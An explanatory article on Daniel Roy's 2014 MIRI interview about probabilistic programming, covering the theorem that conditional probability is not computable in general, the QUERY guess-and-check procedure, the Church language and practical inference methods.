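# Daniel Roy's 2014 MIRI interview on probabilistic programming and AI

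## The interview and the ideas it assumes

*Daniel Roy on probabilistic programming and AI* (2014) is a short written interview on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, asked Daniel Roy, an assistant professor of statistics at the University of Toronto, four questions about probabilistic programming and what it might contribute to artificial intelligence. In probabilistic programming, people describe uncertain situations with computer programs that make random choices. MIRI's blog archive (2014) lists the interview under 4 September 2014.

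MIRI wrote in its *2014 review* (2015) that its core goal was to help create a field of research on how to get good outcomes from future AI agents with highly general capabilities. Muehlhauser wrote in MIRI's *2013 in review strategic and expository research* (2014) that he interviewed academics to test MIRI's assumptions on people who might disagree with them, to learn things relevant to its strategy, and to get to know researchers who might one day contribute.

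Interviews also took little staff time. Muehlhauser estimated a few hours for each, compared with 5 to 25 for even a short analysis post. MIRI published 16 interviews in the second half of 2013 and 54 in 2014, and *MIRI's October Newsletter* (2014) lists four new ones from the month Roy's appeared. By then MIRI was winding the series down, having decided in mid-2014 to give interviews less priority because the returns seemed to be diminishing. Nearly all of the 2014 interviews had begun in 2013 or early 2014, so Roy's probably also began some months before it was published.

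Roy earned his degrees at MIT and held two research fellowships at Cambridge before he moved to Toronto. His doctoral thesis, *Computability, inference and modeling in probabilistic programming* (2011), won an MIT prize for the best theses in computer science. He had helped design Church, a probabilistic programming language, and wanted to know how general the software that draws conclusions from such programs could become. Most of his later work is in deep learning and learning theory (the mathematics of when a system trained on some data will do well on new data). In 2017, for instance, he and Gintare Karolina Dziugaite published a way to compute meaningful limits on the error of neural networks with many more parameters than training examples. Roy writes on his home page that he stepped down as research director of Toronto's Vector Institute on 31 December 2025 to join Google DeepMind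 in London as a visiting researcher, on leave from the university.

### The four questions

Muehlhauser first asked in what sense *On the Computability of Conditional Probability* (2010), a paper Roy wrote with Nathanael Ackerman and Cameron Freer, ruled out general algorithms for probabilistic inference. Roy answered that a program can draw perfect samples from a certain distribution on pairs of numbers, but no program can compute the probabilities for one number given the other.

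The second question was how probabilistic programming relates to the old goal of building machines as intelligent as people. Roy replied that AI researchers had built the early systems, and that probabilistic programs are an extremely general way to represent knowledge. He admitted that his own account of how to reason with them, using an operator named QUERY, had ignored how much computation this takes, and that a serious proposal for AI could not ignore it indefinitely.

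Muehlhauser then asked whether QUERY was a "toy model", useful for insight but unlikely to end up inside an advanced system. He thought of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's uncomputable ideal agent, that way. Roy hesitated to call QUERY a toy model. He said it reasons within whatever model a person supplies, whereas AIXI is itself a model, meant to cover everything.

Roy had remarked earlier that AI must study the particular as well as the universal, and Muehlhauser ended by asking for more examples of work on the universal. Roy first objected that Muehlhauser had equated "particular" with "near-term" and "applied". Roy had been thinking of how human minds and human surroundings shape each other. He then gave his interest in noise as an example of the universal, since noise can make an impossible computation possible.

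MIRI ran the interview series because of its interest in AI risk, but Muehlhauser did not ask Roy about the subject and Roy did not raise it.

### Prior, conditioning, posterior

In his answers, Roy assumes the reader knows a fair amount of probability and some theory of computation. An example involving a drawer of coins is enough to introduce most of this background.

Suppose the drawer holds three coins, two of them fair and one with heads on both sides. Someone takes out a coin without looking and tosses it twice. Before the tosses, the probability that it is the two-headed coin is 1/3. This is the prior: the distribution over the unknown quantity (here, which coin it is) before any data come in. Now both tosses land heads. The two-headed coin always does that, and a fair coin does it one time in four, so the two routes to the observation have these probabilities:

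- two-headed coin, then two heads: 1/3 × 1 = 1/3
- fair coin, then two heads: 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6

The total probability of seeing two heads is therefore 1/2. Conditioning on the two heads means throwing away every possibility that conflicts with them and rescaling the rest so that it adds up to 1. The two-headed coin's share becomes 1/3 divided by 1/2, which is 2/3. This new distribution, 2/3 for the two-headed coin and 1/3 for a fair one, is the posterior. In general,

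$$P(\text{unknown} \mid \text{data}) = \frac{P(\text{unknown and data})}{P(\text{data})}.$$

When an experiment has a discrete set of outcomes, as Ackerman and colleagues note, conditioning is in principle just such a ratio. (It may still take a very long time to compute if there are many outcomes to add up.)

Subjectivist statisticians interpret the posterior as a person's updated beliefs. Roy told Muehlhauser that mathematically it is just a conditional distribution, and that every conditional distribution is the posterior of some statistical model. A theorem about what algorithms can do with conditional probability therefore also applies to Bayesian statistics, where the central task is computing the posterior.

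### Models as programs

A few lines of code describe the same drawer:

```
coin  = two-headed with probability 1/3, otherwise fair
toss1 = heads if coin is two-headed, otherwise a fair flip
toss2 = heads if coin is two-headed, otherwise a fair flip
return coin, toss1, toss2
```

This is a probabilistic program. Each run produces one complete story, such as "fair, tails, heads", and the stories occur with the right frequencies. In 600 runs, we would expect about 200 to use the two-headed coin, all showing two heads, and about 400 to use a fair coin, with about 100 of those showing two heads. So about 200 of the roughly 300 runs that show two heads use the two-headed coin, which again gives a posterior of 2/3.

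The code runs only forwards, from the coin to the tosses. Working backwards from the tosses to the coin is a separate task, and a probabilistic programming system is software that automates this kind of inference for whatever program the user has written. The benefit is clearer with larger models, such as the programs Roy mentions that generate a three-dimensional scene at random and render it as a flat image. Conditioning such a program on a photograph yields a guess at the shape of the object in it, without anyone having to write a separate procedure for inferring shapes from images.

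Researchers already had formal languages for probabilistic models, and Roy used the best-known one, the Bayesian network, for comparison. Bayesian networks address a problem of size. The most direct way to specify a distribution over *n* two-valued quantities is to list every combination with its probability, but there are $2^n$ combinations. The coin and two tosses have 8, the coin and ten tosses have 2,048, and every extra toss doubles the list.

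A Bayesian network is a graph with one node for each quantity and arrows that show which quantities depend directly on which others. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every setting of the nodes that point to it. In the drawer example, arrows run from the coin to each toss. No arrow joins the tosses, because once the coin is fixed, one toss doesn't affect the probabilities of another. The coin needs one number (the probability that it is two-headed), and each toss needs two (the probability of heads for each kind of coin). Two tosses therefore require 5 numbers in total, and ten require 21 instead of the 2,048. The graph and tables together determine the whole distribution, and algorithms can often use the missing arrows to condition quickly.

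Roy told Muehlhauser that an algorithm that could condition every finite network of this kind might deserve to be called "general", but that such networks make up a rather small class of distributions. A small change to the program produces a distribution outside this class. If the program tosses a fair coin until the first tails and returns the number of tosses, the answer is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8, and so on without end. The code is a single loop, but no finite set of nodes with finite tables can represent this distribution exactly.

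A network cut off at 50 tosses would be wrong less than once in a quadrillion runs, which is arguably negligible. Roy accepts in his thesis that a finite model can approximate most models as closely as one likes. He objects that the approximation hides whatever made the model simple, much as a long list of machine instructions hides the design of a program. He also thought that grammar, conversation and planning are recursive (a clause can contain a clause), and that a fixed graph is a poor tool for writing them down. These arguments are about convenience and clarity more than about what a network could represent, but they matter a lot to someone who has to build the models.

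### Samplable and computable distributions

Roy wanted to cover the class of samplable distributions. A distribution is samplable if some program can draw samples from it to any accuracy, using fair coin flips as its only source of randomness.

The drawer program needs an event of probability 1/3, which it can produce with fair coin flips. No fixed number of flips is enough, because the resulting probabilities are all fractions whose denominator is a power of 2. But the program can flip twice and choose the two-headed coin on heads-heads, choose a fair coin on heads-tails or tails-heads, and start again on tails-tails. The three results that don't cause a restart are equally likely, so the program chooses the two-headed coin with probability 1/3. The number of flips has no upper limit, but the chance of flipping forever is zero.

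The phrase "to any accuracy" is there for continuous quantities. A program can draw a number uniformly from the interval between 0 and 1 by flipping a coin for each binary digit. It never finishes writing the number down, but after *k* flips it has fixed the number to within $2^{-k}$. Similarly, computer scientists call a real number computable if some program, given any *k*, outputs a fraction within $2^{-k}$ of it. How long the program takes does not matter, so a proof that something is not computable holds however fast the hardware is and however long the program runs.

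Roy gave Muehlhauser two other descriptions of the samplable distributions, both of which explain why they are also called computable distributions. In one description, they are the distributions for which an algorithm can compute lower bounds on the probability of any open set, meaning a set that includes some room around each of its points. One example is the probability that the evenly drawn number falls below 1/3. Two flips give four equally likely cases, and only the first, the numbers from 0 to 1/4, lies wholly below 1/3, so the probability is at least 1/4. Four flips give sixteen cases, of which five lie wholly below 1/3, so the bound rises to 5/16, and six flips raise it to 21/64. The bound approaches 1/3 as the number of flips increases.

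A sampler that outputs exactly 1/3 every time, digit by digit, shows why only lower bounds are available. The probability that it outputs a number below 1/3 is 0. But however many digits have appeared, the next ones might still put the number slightly below 1/3, so someone who sees only the digits can never lower the upper bound. Problems at exact boundaries are typical of the subject.

The other description uses expectations, or long-run averages. For a computable distribution, an algorithm can compute the average value of any bounded continuous function of the outcome to any accuracy. Because the function is continuous, the outcome's later digits barely change its value, so the algorithm can stop before it reaches them. Boundedness keeps a few rare outcomes from dominating the average.

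All three descriptions define the same distributions, which suggests that the class is natural and does not depend on one researcher's choice of definition. Ackerman and colleagues observe that the most expressive probabilistic programming languages can all describe exactly the computable distributions, so a limit on conditioning within this class applies to all of those languages, including any not yet designed.

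### The halting problem

The loop that tosses a coin until the first tails stops with probability 1 if the coin is fair and runs forever if it has two heads. Anyone can see this by reading the code, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine for every program whether it ever stops. This task is called the halting problem.

The proof assumes that a program H can always determine, from the text of a program and its input, whether that program would stop. One could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program would stop when given its own text as input. D loops forever if H outputs yes and stops if H outputs no. If D stops when given its own text, H must have output that it would not, and if D runs forever, H must have output that it would stop. Either way H is wrong about D, so H cannot exist.

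If a program stops, running it long enough will show that it does. No algorithm can confirm, for every program that runs forever, that it will never stop. Running the program can't confirm this, because even after a billion steps it may stop at the next one. A program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes stops only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, so a solution to the halting problem would settle that conjecture and many others.

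Mathematicians use Turing's result to show that other tasks are impossible. They prove that an algorithm for the new task would yield one for the halting problem, so neither can exist. Roy and his coauthors did this for conditioning.

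## Why no algorithm can condition every model

Ackerman, Freer and Roy posted their theorem as a preprint in 2010, presented it at a logic conference in 2011 and published a longer journal version in 2019. Roy put the question to Muehlhauser roughly as follows: is there an algorithm that can take any program that samples two quantities, X and Y, and compute the distribution of Y given X = x for almost every value x? ("Almost every" allows failures as long as their total probability is zero.) Such an algorithm exists, though it is inefficient, if X has finitely many possible values, but not if X can be any number between 0 and 1.

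### Observations with probability zero

A number X drawn uniformly from the interval between 0 and 1 falls in a subinterval of width *w* with probability *w*, but it equals 0.25, or any other exact value, with probability 0. The ratio that defines conditional probability therefore becomes 0/0 when conditioning on an exact value of X.

One way around this is to condition on a narrow interval and then shrink it. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin. On heads, X is a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and on tails it is the larger of two such numbers. An interval of width *w* centred on 0.25 contains X with probability *w* after heads and *w*/2 after tails, since the larger of two draws is less likely to be that small. Given that X is in the interval, the probability of heads is *w*/(*w* + *w*/2), or 2/3. The width cancels, so 2/3 is the natural answer for X = 0.25 exactly. The factors 1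 and 1/2 are the densities of X at 0.25 after heads and after tails, where a density is a function whose integral over a region gives the probability of that region. With continuous data, Bayes' rule weights the possibilities by densities like these.

The shrinking intervals don't always settle on a limit, however. Since Kolmogorov's work in 1933, probability theorists have instead defined the answers for all values of X together, as a function *f* that satisfies

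$$P(\text{heads and } X \in A) = \int_A f(x)\, P_X(dx)$$

for every reasonable set A of values. Such a function always exists. But changing it at a single x of probability zero leaves every integral the same, so the definition doesn't fix its value at any such point, and a statistician wants the value at the one x that came up. Continuity solves this problem. If two continuous functions satisfied the equation but differed at some x, they would differ in the same direction throughout a small interval around x, and their integrals over that interval would disagree (provided X can land there). So there is at most one continuous answer at the values X can take.

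### A coin and a list of fractions

No algorithm can condition even this simple model. Suppose we toss a fair coin. If it lands tails, we draw X uniformly from the interval between 0 and 1. If it lands heads, we draw X from a fixed list of all the rational numbers in that interval, choosing the first with probability 1/2, the second with 1/4, and so on. A uniformly drawn number is rational with probability 0, so the probability of heads given X is 1 if X is rational and 0 if it is irrational.

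No program can compute this function from the digits of X. If a program outputs an answer, it does so after reading finitely many digits, so it must give the same answer for every number that begins with those digits. However many digits it reads, some of these numbers are rational and others are irrational. After 0.5 and a million zeros, for example, X could still be 1/2 or a slightly larger irrational number. In general, computable functions must be continuous, and this one is continuous nowhere.

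This failure is fairly mild, though. A program could output 1 if X lies in a tiny window around one of the first ten fractions on the list, and 0 otherwise. It would be wrong when the coin picked a later fraction, which has probability 1/2048, or when an irrational number fell in a window. With narrow enough windows, its average error is below 1/1000, and checking more fractions reduces the error further. Roy and his coauthors therefore looked for a model in which the answer is continuous but no program can compute it, even approximately on average.

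### A sampler that runs other programs

Their main construction starts from a numbered list of all programs: program 0, program 1 and so on. The sampler works like this:

1. Choose a program number N, which equals *n* with probability (4/5) × 5⁻ⁿ. Program 0 has probability 0.8, program 1 has 0.16 and program 2 has 0.032.
2. Draw two numbers V and U evenly between 0 and 1, and a biased bit C that is 1 with probability 1/3.
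3. Run program N and write one binary digit of X per step. While the program is running, copy the digits of V. At the step where it stops, write C. From then on, copy the digits of U.

The sampler never gets stuck, because computing 20 digits of X requires running program N for about 20 steps, whether or not N would stop later.

It does matter for the distribution of X. If program N runs forever, X is simply V, and its density is 1 everywhere. If the program instead stops after three digits of V, the fourth digit is C. When the interval is divided into 16 equal strips, the fourth binary digit alternates between 0 and 1 from strip to strip, starting with 0. Since C is 0 with probability 2/3, the density alternates between 4/3 and 2/3. If the program stops after 99 digits, the pattern is the same but has 2¹⁰⁰ strips, too fine to see in any plot. An algorithm that could always tell very fine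 alternating strips from a flat density would solve the halting problem.

Conditioning N on X requires determining whether programs ever stop. Suppose that program 0 is an infinite loop, so the density of X given N = 0 is 1. The prior probability of program 2 is 1/25 that of program 0. Given X = x, Bayes' rule multiplies that ratio by the density of X at x under program 2. The ratio is therefore 0.040 if program 2 runs forever, and about 0.053 or 0.027 if it stops. An algorithm that computed the two conditional probabilities to a few decimal places would determine whether program 2 ever stops, and with more decimal places it would do the same for any other program, which Turing proved no algorithm can do.

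(The algorithm may fail for some rare values of x, but this doesn't help. One can feed it finite strings of digits until one of them produces an answer. That answer then applies to a whole interval of values, so it can't be one of the rare failures.)

A single conditional probability is in fact enough. Let $a_n(x)$ be three times the density of X at x under program *n*. It equals 3 if the program runs forever and 2 or 4 if it stops. With program 0 still an infinite loop, Bayes' rule gives

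$$P(N = 0 \mid X = x) = \frac{3}{a_0(x) + a_1(x)/5 + a_2(x)/25 + \cdots}.$$

The denominator, written in base 5, has the digits $a_0, a_1, a_2$ and so on. Because only the digits 2, 3 and 4 occur, one can read off as many digits as one wants from a good enough approximation. A 3 means that the corresponding program runs forever. So the posterior probability of program 0 is enough to solve the halting problem for every program on the list.

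Roy spoke of a pair of numbers between 0 and 1. The paper constructs such a pair by replacing N with a number Y and letting the interval that contains Y determine the program.

The theorem shows that there is one fixed model, with a short sampler, that no program can condition, even one written specially for it. Like any proof of noncomputability, the result has nothing to do with speed. Nobody would use this model to analyse data, though, and its difficulty comes entirely from the arbitrary programs it runs. The theorem rules out an algorithm that conditions every samplable distribution on a continuous observation, but it leaves open whether an algorithm exists for a given useful model. If "general inference" means covering all samplable distributions, as Roy explained to Muehlhauser, then the paper rules it out.

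### Weaker demands that also fail

Roy and his coauthors proved that even an algorithm allowed to fail for some values of x cannot work on any set of values that has probability above 5/6 under their model.

Given the strips' densities, three quarters of the interval's length can hold a probability of at most 1/2 × 4/3 + 1/4 × 2/3 = 5/6, so a set R with a higher probability must cover more than three quarters of the length. Suppose an algorithm works on R, and consider program 1. Once $a_0$ is known, the algorithm yields the number $a_1 + a_2/5 + \cdots$ for each x in R. This number is above 3 if $a_1$ is 3 or 4, and below 3 if $a_1$ is 2. If program 1 runs forever, the number is above 3 throughout R, and so on more than three quarters of the interval. If the program stops, the number is above 3 within R only in the dense strips, which make up half the interval. The algorithm's output could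 be anything outside R, but that adds less than a quarter, so the total stays below three quarters.

So one can run program 1 and, at the same time, measure the region where the output is above 3. Either the program stops or the measured length passes three quarters, but not both. This shows whether program 1 stops, and the same procedure works for program 2 and the rest. The argument also rules out programs with a small average error, which were good enough for the coin and the list of fractions.

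In the main construction, the conditional probabilities jump at the edges of the strips, although X lands on an edge with probability 0. A modified construction replaces the jumps with smooth ramps, which makes the conditional probabilities continuous everywhere. Algorithms still fail on every set with probability above 11/12.

There are simpler examples if the conditional distribution doesn't have to be continuous. *Conditional probabilities and van Lambalgen theorem revisited* (Bauwens, Shen and Takahashi, 2016) uses a number α that a program can approach from below but that no program can compute. (One such number is the sum of 2⁻ⁿ⁻¹ over every *n* for which program *n* stops.) A sampler for one of the paper's distributions draws Y evenly between 0 and 1 and writes random binary digits for X, while comparing Y with better and better lower bounds on α. If a bound ever exceeds Y, the sampler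 writes only zeros from then on. So if the digits of X don't end in zeros forever, Y is at least α. Given such an X, Y is evenly distributed between α and 1, and no program can compute that distribution, because it could then compute α. The paper points out that the conditional distribution is continuous in the original example but not in this one.

Roy and his coauthors also proved a theorem about programs that report only partial information about the answer. Such a program takes a description of a distribution and a value x, and prints only true facts about Y given X = x, such as "the probability that Y is below 1/2 is more than 1/10". It may also print nothing. Suppose it accepts a class of distributions that includes all those with finitely many outcomes, where each outcome has a rational probability and rational coordinates. Then for any computable distribution and any computable x,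 there is a description of that distribution for which the program prints nothing. This holds even when X and Y are independent and uniformly distributed.

The proof relies on the fact that a partial description of a joint distribution doesn't determine the distribution of Y given X = x. If X = x has probability zero, moving a billionth of the total probability onto that value, paired with any distribution for Y, hardly changes the joint distribution. But Y given X = x now has whatever distribution was chosen. The proof then constructs a description that refers to itself, much like the program D in Turing's proof. It lists more and more precise information about the original distribution while running the fact-printing program on its own text. If the program printed a fact, the description would switch to a nearby distribution that fits everything listed so far but makes the fact false. Since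 the program prints only true facts, it never prints one, and the description never switches.

This is a worst case over descriptions. The same program might do perfectly well with the ordinary description of two independent numbers.

### How far conditioning is from computable

In *On Computability and Disintegration*, Ackerman, Freer and Roy (2015) measured how hard conditioning is by comparing it with an operation called Lim. A disintegration is the function that assigns to each x the distribution of Y given X = x. Lim takes a convergent sequence and returns its limit, with no information about how quickly the sequence converges. Lim is not computable, because an algorithm for it could decide whether any given program stops, which no algorithm can do. It would only need to find the limit of a sequence that is 0 at each step while the program is running and 1 at each step after it stops,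 since that limit is 1 exactly when the program stops.

For models with a unique continuous answer, conditioning is exactly as hard as Lim. One use of either operation, with ordinary computation before and after, is enough to carry out the other.

Lim is enough for conditioning because an algorithm can condition on shorter and shorter intervals around x. Each interval has positive probability, so conditioning on it only requires dividing one probability by another, and the results converge to the right answer. In the sampler that runs other programs, conditioning on the first 20 digits of X requires running programs for only about 20 steps. More digits give better approximations to the answer for the exact X, but no algorithm can work out how many digits are enough for a given accuracy.

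Ackerman and colleagues use waves instead of strips to show that conditioning is at least as hard. Each program *m* has two labels, 2*m* and 2*m* + 1, and the sampler draws a label together with X. If program *m* stops at step *k*, the density of X is 1 + cos(2ᵏ⁺¹πx) under the first label and 1 − cos(2ᵏ⁺¹πx) under the second. If the program never stops, both densities are flat. The two waves cancel, so X on its own is evenly distributed. A late stopping time gives a very fine wave, which averages out over any wider strip, so the sampler can write the early digits of X without determining whether the program will stop. But at x = 0 the cosine equals 1 no matter how fine the wave is, so given X = 0, the first label is twice as probable if the program stops as if it never stops. For program 0, these probabilities are 1/2 and 1/4.

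They also found a single computable distribution, this time without a continuous answer, that is as hard to condition as Lim is to compute. Part of its observation is an infinite string of bits, and one can pose any problem that Lim solves by choosing the string.

### Models that algorithms can condition

When X is discrete and each of its values has positive probability, an algorithm that can tell those values apart can condition on X using only the ratio from the drawer of coins example. It can also run the model repeatedly until X takes the observed value, then keep the value of Y from that run.

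For continuous X, the usual route is Bayes' rule with densities. Let $p(x \mid y)$ be the density of X at x when Y = y. The probability that Y lies in a set B is then

$$P(Y \in B \mid X = x) = \frac{\int_B p(x \mid y)\,P_Y(dy)}{\int p(x \mid y)\,P_Y(dy)}.$$

If the density is positive, bounded and computable, an algorithm can compute the denominator, because it is the average of a bounded computable function over a computable distribution. An algorithm can also compute the numerator as long as the boundary of B has probability zero, and the probabilities of such sets determine the whole distribution of Y. Normal, gamma and other standard families have suitable densities, so this case covers most everyday statistics. Roy told Muehlhauser that people who work with such models would not be surprised to find the conditions for Bayes' theorem on the list.

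The sampler that runs other programs also has a density, which never exceeds 4/3. That bound is not enough for conditioning, because no algorithm can evaluate the density for every program number. Doing so would require knowing which programs stop.

Models with infinitely many parameters often have no density of this kind. Freer and Roy found a method for some of these models, in which the data are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint probability. Repeated tosses of a coin with an unknown bias are an example. By de Finetti's theorem, such data behave like independent draws from some unknown distribution, and Freer and Roy showed how to turn a sampler for the data into an algorithm for the posterior over that distribution. Conditioning also becomes computable when suitable random noise blurs the observation.

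In *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Conditional Probability and Bayesian Updating in Programming*, Di Gianantonio and Edalat (2025) instead change what counts as an event. They trace the noncomputability to events that no finite observation can confirm. Enough digits of X can confirm that it lies strictly between 0.24 and 0.26, for example, but no finite number of digits can confirm that it is exactly 0.25. They therefore define an event as a pair of disjoint open sets, one where a finite observation can confirm the event and one where it can rule the event out. Conditional probability is computable under this definition. The definition fits measurement well, since instruments report a limited number of digits. It doesn't recover the answer for an exact value of X in the pathological models, because that answer is a limit with no computable rate of convergence.

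## How QUERY conditions a program, and what it costs

Running a model repeatedly until its output matches the observation works for any program, as long as the observation has positive probability. Roy and his coauthors called this procedure QUERY, and Roy used it to explain to Muehlhauser why probabilistic programs matter to AI. Because these programs represent uncertainty as random computation, he thought QUERY could be used to reason about the arrival of spam, the spread of a disease through a network, or the light that hits a retina.

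### Church and the pitch to machine learning

As a graduate student at MIT, Roy designed the Church language with Noah Goodman, Vikash Mansinghka, Keith Bonawitz and Joshua Tenenbaum. They worked in a cognitive science laboratory where people kept inventing new models, and they wanted a language rich enough to express them all. Their paper, *Church* (2012), which they first presented in 2008, describes a relative of the programming language Lisp in which evaluating an expression means drawing a sample. A query expression draws a conditional sample. The drawer of coins looks roughly like this:

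```
(query
  (define two-headed (flip 1/3))
  (define toss1 (if two-headed true (flip 1/2)))
  (define toss2 (if two-headed true (flip 1/2)))
  two-headed
  (and toss1 toss2))
```

A query lists the definitions, then the quantity of interest, then the condition, as *A Lambda-Calculus Foundation for Universal Probabilistic Programming* (2015) explains. This query returns "true" two-thirds of the time.

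Church can also store random choices for reuse. A program might pick a person's eye colour at random on first use and keep that colour afterwards. The programmer doesn't have to list the people in advance, so a model can contain as many as the data require.

Roy thought the machine learning community was "somewhat allergic to AI", so its members usually heard the more practical argument that probabilistic programming might let experts build much larger models and let many more non-experts model their own data. On this basis, the US defence research agency DARPA funded a programme called PPAML, which began in March 2013. DARPA's *Probabilistic Programming for Advancing Machine Learning* gives five aims, including shorter code, lower development costs and less need for expertise. Roy estimated that there were about eight teams. One contractor, Charles River Analytics, announced a 46-month contract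 worth over $5.7 million.

Goodman led a PPAML team at Stanford until August 2018. The team's final report, *Amortized Inference for Probabilistic Programs* (2019), describes two languages that came out of the work. WebPPL runs in JavaScript, and universities adopted it for cognitive modelling and data analysis. The team built Pyro with Uber for models that contain neural networks. The team also made inference much faster in several settings. There is less evidence that the work opened the field to non-experts, which the team still described as a promise in the report's conclusion.

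### Run, check, try again

Freer, Roy and Tenenbaum (2012), in *Towards Common-Sense Reasoning via Conditional Simulation*, a chapter for the centenary of Turing's birth, define QUERY as a program with two inputs. The first is a model program P. The second is a program C that checks a condition and outputs 1 or 0. QUERY works as follows:

1. Generate a fresh string of random bits and run C on it.
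2. If C outputs 1, run P on the same bits and return the result.
3. If C outputs 0, discard the bits and go back to step 1.

C and P must use the same random bits. Otherwise, QUERY would check one imaginary patient's symptoms and return another's diseases. Once the bits are fixed, P is deterministic, so C can recompute anything P computes and check it.

In the chapter's first example, P picks a whole number from 1 to 180, and C accepts it if 2, 3 and 5 all divide it. Only 30, 60, 90, 120, 150 and 180 pass. They were equally likely to begin with, so QUERY returns each with probability 1/6. Each try succeeds with probability 6/180, or 1/30, so QUERY needs about 30 tries on average.

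### A fever and a sore neck

The chapter's main example is a model of patients with 11 possible diseases and 7 symptoms. Freer and colleagues invented the numbers. The program first decides at random, and separately for each disease, whether the patient has it. Each disease present then gets a chance to cause each symptom, and each symptom can also appear without any of the listed diseases. For a patient with a fever and a sore neck, these are some of the relevant probabilities:

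| | Patient has it | Causes fever | Causes sore neck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza | 0.08 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Meningitis | 0.003 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| No listed cause | – | 0.06 | 0.006 |

A patient whose only disease is influenza avoids a fever if influenza doesn't cause one (probability 0.6) and none arises by itself (0.94). The probability of a fever is therefore 1 − 0.6 × 0.94 = 0.436. The same calculation for a sore neck gives 1 − 0.6 × 0.994 = 0.4036. A patient with no disease has both symptoms with probability 0.06 × 0.006. The other ten diseases are absent in both cases, so their probabilities cancel, and the odds of influenza alone against no disease are

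$$\frac{0.436 \times 0.4036}{0.06 \times 0.006} \times \frac{0.08}{0.92} \approx 42.$$

For meningitis alone, the corresponding figure is about 6. Meningitis is much more likely to cause both symptoms, but influenza is about 27 times as common, so influenza alone is still about 7 times as likely to be the explanation.

The symptoms raise the probability of influenza from 8% to about 48%. If a test then shows meningitis, and the patient has no other disease except possibly influenza, the probability of influenza falls back to 9%, an effect statisticians call explaining away. Meningitis alone produces both symptoms 73% of the time, and adding influenza only raises this to 83%, so the symptoms are now weak evidence for influenza.

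The two diseases are independent in the general population but become dependent once the symptoms are known. This makes conditioning harder, because one can't work out the probability of each disease separately. With eleven diseases, a computer can easily sum over all 2,048 combinations. But the chapter's example is a toy version of QMR-DT, a real diagnostic model that covers hundreds of diseases, which have too many combinations to sum over directly.

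The example also shows what Roy meant by a general representation of knowledge. The program contains 95 probabilities and no rule that leads from a fever and a sore neck to influenza. QUERY can use these probabilities to answer any question about the 18 diseases and symptoms. Each disease or symptom can be known to be present, known to be absent or unknown, which allows 3¹⁸, or about 387 million, states of knowledge. There are also more complicated states, such as knowing that a patient has at least two symptoms. The program can also run forward, for instance to find how often people with influenza have no symptoms.

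The answers depend on the model, of course. Freer and colleagues point out that in theirs, one disease can't cause another.

### The cost of guessing

Suppose C accepts a run with probability *p*, and let *N* be the average number of runs that QUERY needs. QUERY always makes one run, and with probability 1 − *p* it has to start again. So *N* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*N*, which gives *N* = 1/*p*. This explains Roy's statement to Muehlhauser that the running time is inversely proportional to the probability of the data.

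By the chapter's numbers, a patient has both a fever and a sore neck with probability 0.0354, so QUERY needs about 28 runs for each sample. If the program generates ten independent patients and all ten must have both symptoms, QUERY needs 28.3¹⁰, or about 3.2 × 10¹⁴, runs. In one PPAML experiment, Stanford's team drew about a billion samples per second from small models on a graphics processor. At that speed, one sample for the ten patients would take almost four days, and one sample for twenty patients would take trillions of years.

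Here a person could treat the ten patients separately, which takes about 283 runs in total, but QUERY doesn't search for such shortcuts. This one also stops working if the patients share an unknown, such as whether there is an epidemic.

The wording of a condition can also greatly change how many runs it takes to meet it. In *Probabilistic Programming and Machine Learning*, the Oxford computer scientist Sam Staton considers a poll in which 51 of 100 people support a candidate. His program draws the candidate's true vote share uniformly between 0 and 1, then simulates 100 answers. The candidate wins in 58% of the runs that match the poll. Under this model, every total from 0 to 100 is equally likely, so matching the total takes about 101 runs. Matching the 100 answers in their exact order would take about 10³¹ runs, even though the order gives no further information about who will win.

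If the observation is an exact value of a continuous quantity, *p* is zero and QUERY never stops.

Roy accepted that guess and check is useful only for toy data sets in most statistical settings, and he told Muehlhauser that state-of-the-art systems "work nothing like this". But he hesitated to call QUERY a "toy model" because he considered it an important conceptual model of conditioning. People who can reason about how a program runs often find conditional probability difficult, and QUERY explains it in terms they know. Freer and colleagues had already written that they intended QUERY to define distributions, which other algorithms could then sample, rather than to be run in practice.

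This seems right to me as a description of what QUERY is for, though accepting it means conceding the practical half of Muehlhauser's question. One could likewise define sorting as shuffling a list until it is in order. Nobody would sort that way, but the definition is correct, and one can use it to check a faster method.

### How working systems avoid guess and check

A simple improvement is to weight runs instead of rejecting them. In the medical example, the program can draw only the diseases and then calculate the probability of the two symptoms given those diseases. A run with influenza alone gets a weight of 0.176, and a run with no disease gets 0.00036. The weighted runs approximate the posterior. The method wastes less work than guess and check, but about 73% of the runs have no disease and contribute almost nothing.

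For continuous data, the weight is a density, so the method can condition on exact values that would keep QUERY running forever. According to Saad's *Bayes Rule for Conditioning Probabilistic Programs* (2026), the major languages Gen, Pyro, Stan and PyMC all use densities this way. Most of their algorithms do more than weight independent runs.

**Markov chain Monte Carlo** starts from one possible explanation and repeatedly proposes a change to it. If the current explanation is influenza alone, the algorithm might propose meningitis alone. That is about a seventh as likely, so the algorithm accepts the change about one time in seven. It always accepts the reverse change. In the long run, it spends about seven times as long on influenza alone as on meningitis alone, which matches their relative probabilities. It needs only the ratio of the two probabilities, so the tiny total probability of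 the data cancels out. However, it can take a very long time to move between good explanations if everything between them is unlikely.

Simple versions also rerun the whole program for every proposal. The Stanford team stored and reused the results of earlier function calls, which made proposals 20 to 100 times faster on several common models.

**Sequential Monte Carlo** runs many copies of the program and introduces the data one piece at a time. After each piece, it duplicates the copies that fit well and drops those that fit badly. If the data come from ten patients, it can discard a bad guess about an epidemic after the first few. The Stanford team used a version of this method to steer programs that generate computer graphics. When computing time was short, this version's results often scored nearly twice as high as those from Markov chains or ordinary sequential Monte Carlo.

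**Variational inference** replaces sampling with optimisation. It adjusts the parameters of a simpler family of distributions to find the member closest to the posterior. This can be fast on large data sets, but the answer remains wrong if nothing in the family resembles the posterior. The Stanford team also trained neural networks to propose good explanations, so that work on earlier data sets would speed up later ones.

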